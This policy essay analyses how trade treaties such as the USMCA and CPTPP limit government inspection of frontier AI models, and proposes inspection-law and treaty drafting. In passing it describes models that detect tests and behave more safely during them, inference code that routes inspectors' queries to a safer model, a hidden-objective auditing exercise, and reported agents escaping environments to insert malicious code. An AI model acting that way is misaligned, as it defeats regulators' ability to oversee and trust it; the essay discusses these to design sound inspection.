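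The Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect on schedule in August 2026, two months after Parliament approved the American deal. In a speech described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep enforcing the rules despite Washington's opposition to international regulation. She cited cases from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Such incidents probably made it harder for the EU to retreat on inspection than on taxes or network fees, because any government that gave up inspection would share the blame for the next incident.

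On the public record, tariff threats have influenced governments more than treaties have. That record is somewhat misleading, because it includes the threats presidents announce but not the private memos of trade lawyers. Treaties may have altered many more laws than the record shows, though probably in smaller ways than tariff threats have.

Pressure from treaties and pressure from tariffs are also merging. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, has asked the US government to treat the AI Act as a trade barrier (ICLE), which could lead to tariffs without any treaty case. The United States now also uses tariff threats to obtain treaty promises. *The New Containment Doctrine*, published by the think tank CSIS, lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Argentina, Guatemala and El Salvador among the countries whose trade agreements with Washington contain clauses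 against digital regulation. According to CSIS, the administration could not undo the EU's rules and is trying to stop other countries from adopting them. If one of these governments later decides against inspecting American models, it may be impossible to tell whether it was deterred by the treaty or by the tariffs that would follow a breach.

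## How could a mandate or a treaty be written to protect inspection from challenge?

A government can change its inspection law on its own, but it needs the other parties' agreement to change a treaty. Drafting the law carefully removes most of the treaty risk, though it also limits what inspectors can discover.

The EU has already done some redrafting of this kind. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes Euractiv's account of a note that the European Commission's trade department wrote on 9 April 2021, shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The department wanted the draft to stop promising regulators and private assessors "full" access to source code, to limit the assessors' access to checking whether a high-risk system complied with the law, and to bind everyone who saw the code to confidentiality. The Commission made all these changes.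 They look modest, because removing the word "full" makes little difference to an inspector who can still demand whatever code a stated purpose requires.

### Drafting the law

Country A should start with its compute threshold, because nearly all the treaties forbid discrimination. *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports the view of Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, that neutral digital policies are hard to design when so many of the largest companies are American. Country A can't change that, but it can publish the technical reasons for its threshold and apply it to domestic and state-funded developers too. It could also correct for models the threshold misclassifies by copying two rules from the AI Act. A company above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the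 threshold as posing one. But Country A shouldn't exempt a developer merely because its model passed black-box tests, since a model may detect a test and behave more safely during it.

The law should name the dangers it addresses, such as serious help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Other harms, such as bad financial advice from chatbots, belong in a different law. A narrow purpose makes it easier to show that an inspection is necessary, and it keeps Country A from giving a trade panel one reason and an investment tribunal another. Ministers should also keep to that purpose in their speeches, because a Canadian minister's remarks to parliament helped S.D. Myers win its discrimination claim.

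F's weights should stay on computers that F controls. This avoids a forced transfer and the need for a custodian, which thieves could attack. But most of F's computers are in its home country, where Country A's officials may not exercise official powers without that country's consent. Other regulators have dealt with this problem by controlling access to their own markets. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories abroad and can keep out the products of a factory that refuses inspection. China long prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, China agreed to the inspections, which took place in Hong Kong.

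Country A could similarly let F choose any site that meets a published security standard, whether at its headquarters, at its local office or in a third country. F must have a real choice, because the USMCA forbids a state from making a company use local computing facilities.

Inspectors working at F's site need to know that they are examining the model F sells. It would help to use a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string. F would compute the hash in front of the inspectors, then compute it again from the copy on its commercial servers. If the strings match, the files are identical, and the regulator can keep the string without learning anything useful about the weights. F would have to register any compressed version separately, since compression changes the weights.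 A hash can't prove that the servers run the file F shows, so the inspectors should also send the same questions to the inspected model and the public service and compare the answers.

The law should give the power to demand access to a named regulator, not to a research institute or an audit firm. Outside specialists could work under the regulator's direction, which keeps the inspection within the USMCA exception for access by a "regulatory body". Each access order should identify the model and the risk under examination. Inspectors should need a separate order to obtain source code, and it should explain what they suspect and why examining the model's behaviour and internals can't confirm or rule it out.

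Confidentiality rules should cover everyone who takes part in an inspection, with criminal penalties for leaks and a ban on working for a competitor for a year or two afterwards. That ban weakens F's argument that an inspector is a private person who acquires its technology. Country A should also accept liability for leaks.

Country A should publish the law at least six months before it takes effect, which is the normal minimum under the CPTPP for new product requirements, and give each developer a few weeks' notice of a routine inspection. Coupang resisted a Korean inspection partly because it had received no notice. Because notice gives a dishonest developer time to prepare, F should have to record its model's hash and preserve its files on the day it receives notice. The regulator should still be able to arrive unannounced if it suspects a breach. It should have 30 days to finish an inspection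 and should have to justify any extension in writing, which F should be able to challenge in court. Minor updates to the model shouldn't start a new 30-day period.

Finally, the ministry should record the lighter options it considered and, where it can, test them. It could plant a dangerous behaviour in a model and see which inspectors find it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not. The exercise doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, but it is better evidence than most governments have. If the ministry's tests show that a lighter option works as well, F will quote them, and the ministry should adopt that option.

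### Country A's second draft

Suppose Country A adopts all this. It keeps the 30-day inspection and the quarterly compute reports, but now publishes the compute figures only as ranges. F keeps a sealed copy of each released version and gives the regulator the copy's hash, instead of placing the weights with a local custodian.

| Treaty risk | First draft | Second draft | Why some risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
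| CPTPP source code clause | High if inspectors read inference code | Low | Inspectors may need the code if they suspect tampering |
| USMCA source code clause | Moderate, mainly because the law lacks safeguards | Low | A panel might decide that a "specific" inspection requires suspicion |
| Ban on forced local storage | Serious under the USMCA | Very low | F might claim that its choice of site isn't real |
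| CPTPP ban on forced technology transfer | Moderate for escrow | Very low | Inspectors remember what they have seen |
| Discrimination | Depends on the threshold | Lower | Most developers above the threshold are still foreign |
| Investor claim over leaked weights | Unlikely but very expensive | Very low | Inspectors could still leak training methods |
| Investor claim over unfair treatment | Low | Lower | Officials can still behave badly |
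| American tariffs | High for a country that depends on exports to the United States | Much the same | A president can impose tariffs without a treaty breach |

In exchange, Country A becomes more dependent on F, which might go bankrupt or refuse to open the sealed copy. Threatening fines or suspended sales works better for a country with a large market, because F could leave a small one and take the evidence with it.

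Inspectors also lose their routine view of the source code. A dishonest developer could write inference code that recognises inspectors' questions and sends them to a safer model, and examining the weights wouldn't reveal this. Comparing the inspected model with the public service might catch a crude version, but finding a careful one would probably require reading the code. Under the CPTPP, Country A would then have to argue that its demand for the code was part of an investigation and not a condition of sale. Country A can't remove that problem by drafting its domestic law better, so it would need to change the treaty.

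### Two opposing proposals for the USMCA

The current review of the USMCA gives its members a chance to rewrite the source code clause, but American companies and their critics want opposite changes.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) proposes an AI annex in which the three governments would promise not to require disclosure of model weights as a condition of marketing an AI application. They would also base any mandatory rules on risk and avoid using "arbitrary numerical thresholds of user base or compute power to disadvantage specific suppliers".

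CCIA's reasons are mainly commercial. Most of its members typically earn more than half their revenue abroad, and it puts American exports of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico at about $75 billion in 2024. It argues that the administration's plan to export American AI depends on rules like the USMCA's, and notes that other countries have copied those rules in agreements among themselves. CCIA fears that a long renegotiation would weaken the digital chapter, so it would rather keep the existing text and add to it.

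The annex doesn't define "disclosure". A narrow reading would still let inspectors experiment on a model through a tool that never shows them the weights, but a broad one would forbid most white-box access. The wording on thresholds is also ambiguous. It could rule out any number that a company considers arbitrary, or only numbers aimed at particular companies. CCIA is right that compute is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator has to decide whom to inspect before it knows what the inspection will find, and companies could easily call a decision made without a numerical threshold even more arbitrary.

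Another part of the proposal would require each government to accept conformity assessments done in the other countries. If Canada required inspections while the United States relied on voluntary audits, an American developer might offer a private American audit instead of admitting Canadian inspectors. The annex would also bind the United States. California's AI law depends on a compute threshold, and if Congress implemented the annex on the same terms as the rest of the USMCA, the Justice Department could sue California for breaching the annex.

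Other groups broadly support the industry's position. CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, wants to keep the current ban on demanding source code and algorithms. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has proposed turning the digital trade chapter into a "digital economy and security chapter" that covers AI, partly to counter Chinese influence.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, want any revised agreement to drop the source code clause. In a letter of 22 July to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, they argue that the clause goes far beyond what companies need to prevent theft of their intellectual property and stops regulators from screening AI systems before they do harm (Rep. Schakowsky's office, 2026). They also object that it restricts American federal and state governments as well as foreign ones. Jayapal (2025), another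 Democratic member of Congress, had made a similar complaint the previous November. The harms that Warren and Schakowsky describe include prices based on surveillance of customers, monitoring of workers, and chatbots that have inappropriate conversations with children. Catastrophic risks are not their main concern, but deleting the clause would help frontier inspections too.

They overstate how strict the present clause is by saying it allows access only within open investigations, although the exception also mentions inspections and examinations. They also say the industry wants to stop governments from asking how model weights operate, which goes further than CCIA's text. Their argument about theft is more persuasive, because a rule against handing code to competitors doesn't have to prevent a confidential inspection.

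Canada could ask for something between the two. In Policy Options, Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran proposes letting labour and consumer regulators audit defined categories of algorithms on a schedule, without first suspecting a breach. He also wants written confirmation that the agreement's public-interest exceptions cover non-discriminatory measures needed to govern high-risk AI. To inspect frontier models, Canada would have to add safety regulators to his list. So far only the industry has proposed the AI annex, though he calls it an American proposal. He expects Washington to adopt it, but his evidence is a single example, in which the US government took up CCIA's complaint about Canada's cloud plans within months.

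### Where the review stands

On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the USMCA. According to USTR (2025), the agreement ends 16 years after it took effect unless each party confirms it wants another 16-year term. The source code clause will therefore stay in force until 2036 unless the parties change it or one of them withdraws.

AI has not been the main obstacle to renewing the North American trade pact. *US won't renew North American trade pact* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Greer blamed Canada's pursuit of Chinese investment. *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the July talks with Mexico were due to focus on rules about where cars and other goods are made, and on keeping other countries from benefiting from the agreement.

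Digital rules did come up in the talks with Canada. On 18 August Greer announced that a deal would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that nobody explained, according to the trade lawyer Appleton (2026) in *They Already Had Almost Everything*. The talks collapsed three days later. Appleton describes late American demands that Canada stop making streaming services promote Canadian programmes and accept limits on its future trade agreements. Smith (2026), in *The ‘red line’ in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart*, puts more weight on the demand for limits and finds that most countries with new American tariff deals gave Washington some say over their economic policies. An American veto over Canada's future agreements could matter for AI if Canada wanted to negotiate wider inspection rights with another partner.

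The talks have since resumed. On 18 November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described them as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). In early December Greer said that the G20 summit might produce an interim agreement among the three countries, with technical work still to follow (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026). The US government is accepting public comments for the next annual review until 12 January 2027 (Neuffer, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*, 2026), so both the industry and its critics can try again.

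### Ways to change the treaties

| Change | Does it protect pre-release inspection from other governments? | Does it stop investor claims? | What must the parties do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the source code clause | Yes, as far as that clause is concerned | No | Amend the treaty |
| Define source code narrowly | Yes for weights, no for code | No | Amend the treaty, or perhaps issue a joint note |
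| State a right to scheduled inspection | Yes, including code | Only if the right covers the investment chapter | Amend the treaty |
| Copy the CPTPP's tobacco carve-out | No | Yes | Amend the treaty |
| Issue a joint interpretive note | Yes, where the text is ambiguous | Partly | Agree on the note |

Jones and colleagues prefer to delete the source code clause and rely on the trade-secret article that most trade agreements already contain. They would limit that article to conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices" and explicitly exclude regulation of AI from it. Companies can enforce trade-secret rights themselves in national courts, whereas only a government can enforce a source code clause. Jones and colleagues admit that trade-secret protection depends on the other country's courts, which may not enforce it well.

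The best argument for keeping the clause is that it guards against a change of government. Most Favoured Nation points out that digital trade rules mostly commit countries to continue what they already do, so such a rule may have no effect for years, until a government changes its mind. A company would value that assurance, but the same rule could obstruct a country that decides to start inspecting AI.

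American regulators remained bound by these clauses in the USMCA after the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in 2023. New Zealand has also turned against them but is still bound by those in the CPTPP. A country that dislikes these clauses should therefore try to keep them out of its treaties from the start.

If the parties keep the clause, Jones and her co-authors want it to define source code narrowly and exclude APIs. For frontier AI, the definition should also exclude weights, activations and training data by name. Those exclusions would settle the main dispute about white-box access, but they would not let inspectors read inference code or affect a separate promise, like Malaysia's, about "other proprietary knowledge".

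An express right to inspect would give stronger protection. The EU's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand already let regulators see code before release. Jones and her co-authors would define the exception by the task rather than the organisation, so that it covered any assessment "by or on behalf of" a regulator. A ministry could then use private auditors without arguing about whether each firm counts as a conformity assessment body. The right should also apply to the investment chapter, because otherwise F's shareholders could still challenge an inspection that F's home government had accepted. Since a government could abuse inspections to steal technology, the text should require confidentiality and forbid commercial use.

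Article 29.5 of the CPTPP, the tobacco carve-out written in response to cases like Philip Morris's, lets a state refuse investor arbitration over tobacco control measures, even after an investor has filed a claim. Its definition of such measures includes inspection, record-keeping and reporting requirements, so negotiators could adapt it to frontier AI fairly easily. But other governments can still bring a case over tobacco rules, and under an AI version they could still bring one under the source code clause. "AI safety" is also much harder to define than tobacco. A state might use the label to protect a local developer, so its partners would probably insist on a list of covered risks.

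Jones and her co-authors suggest a wider model from the EU-New Zealand agreement, which allows each side to take measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data and says nothing in the agreement affects that protection. The same wording applied to AI would stop governments from challenging inspection, and investors too if the agreement had investor arbitration. Other countries might demand something in return for accepting it. Verheul told Karadeglija that Canada's exemption for cultural policies has limited value because the United States may automatically retaliate when Canada uses it.

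A joint interpretive note is probably the quickest option. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments issued one that limited fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary law, while investors were already suing them. One tribunal thought the note was really an amendment, but tribunals generally followed it. The USMCA also lets its governments issue binding interpretations, so they could declare that a "specific" inspection includes a scheduled inspection of a named model, and that source code does not include weights. They could also declare that it does include weights, so a country under pressure from Washington might be better off with the present ambiguity. A note could not plausibly add a right to read code to the CPTPP, because its text contains no such right.

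### Canada's agreement with the EU

Canada and the EU concluded a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after they began negotiating. The text is not yet public, and Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects publication to take months because lawyers are still checking the wording. The EU must then translate the text and submit it to the Council and the European Parliament, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026).

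Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists areas where Canada keeps its ability to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity and national security. AI safety isn't on the list, although a law about cyberattacks or weapons might fit under one of those headings. Geist thinks the agreement will probably follow the EU's agreement with Singapore, which protects source code, and that the Canadian agreement may become the country's standard for later deals.

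If the new agreement also copies Singapore's exceptions, a Canadian regulator could read a French developer's source code before every release. But Canada's obligations to the United States under the USMCA would stay the same, and American companies make most of the models that a frontier law would cover.
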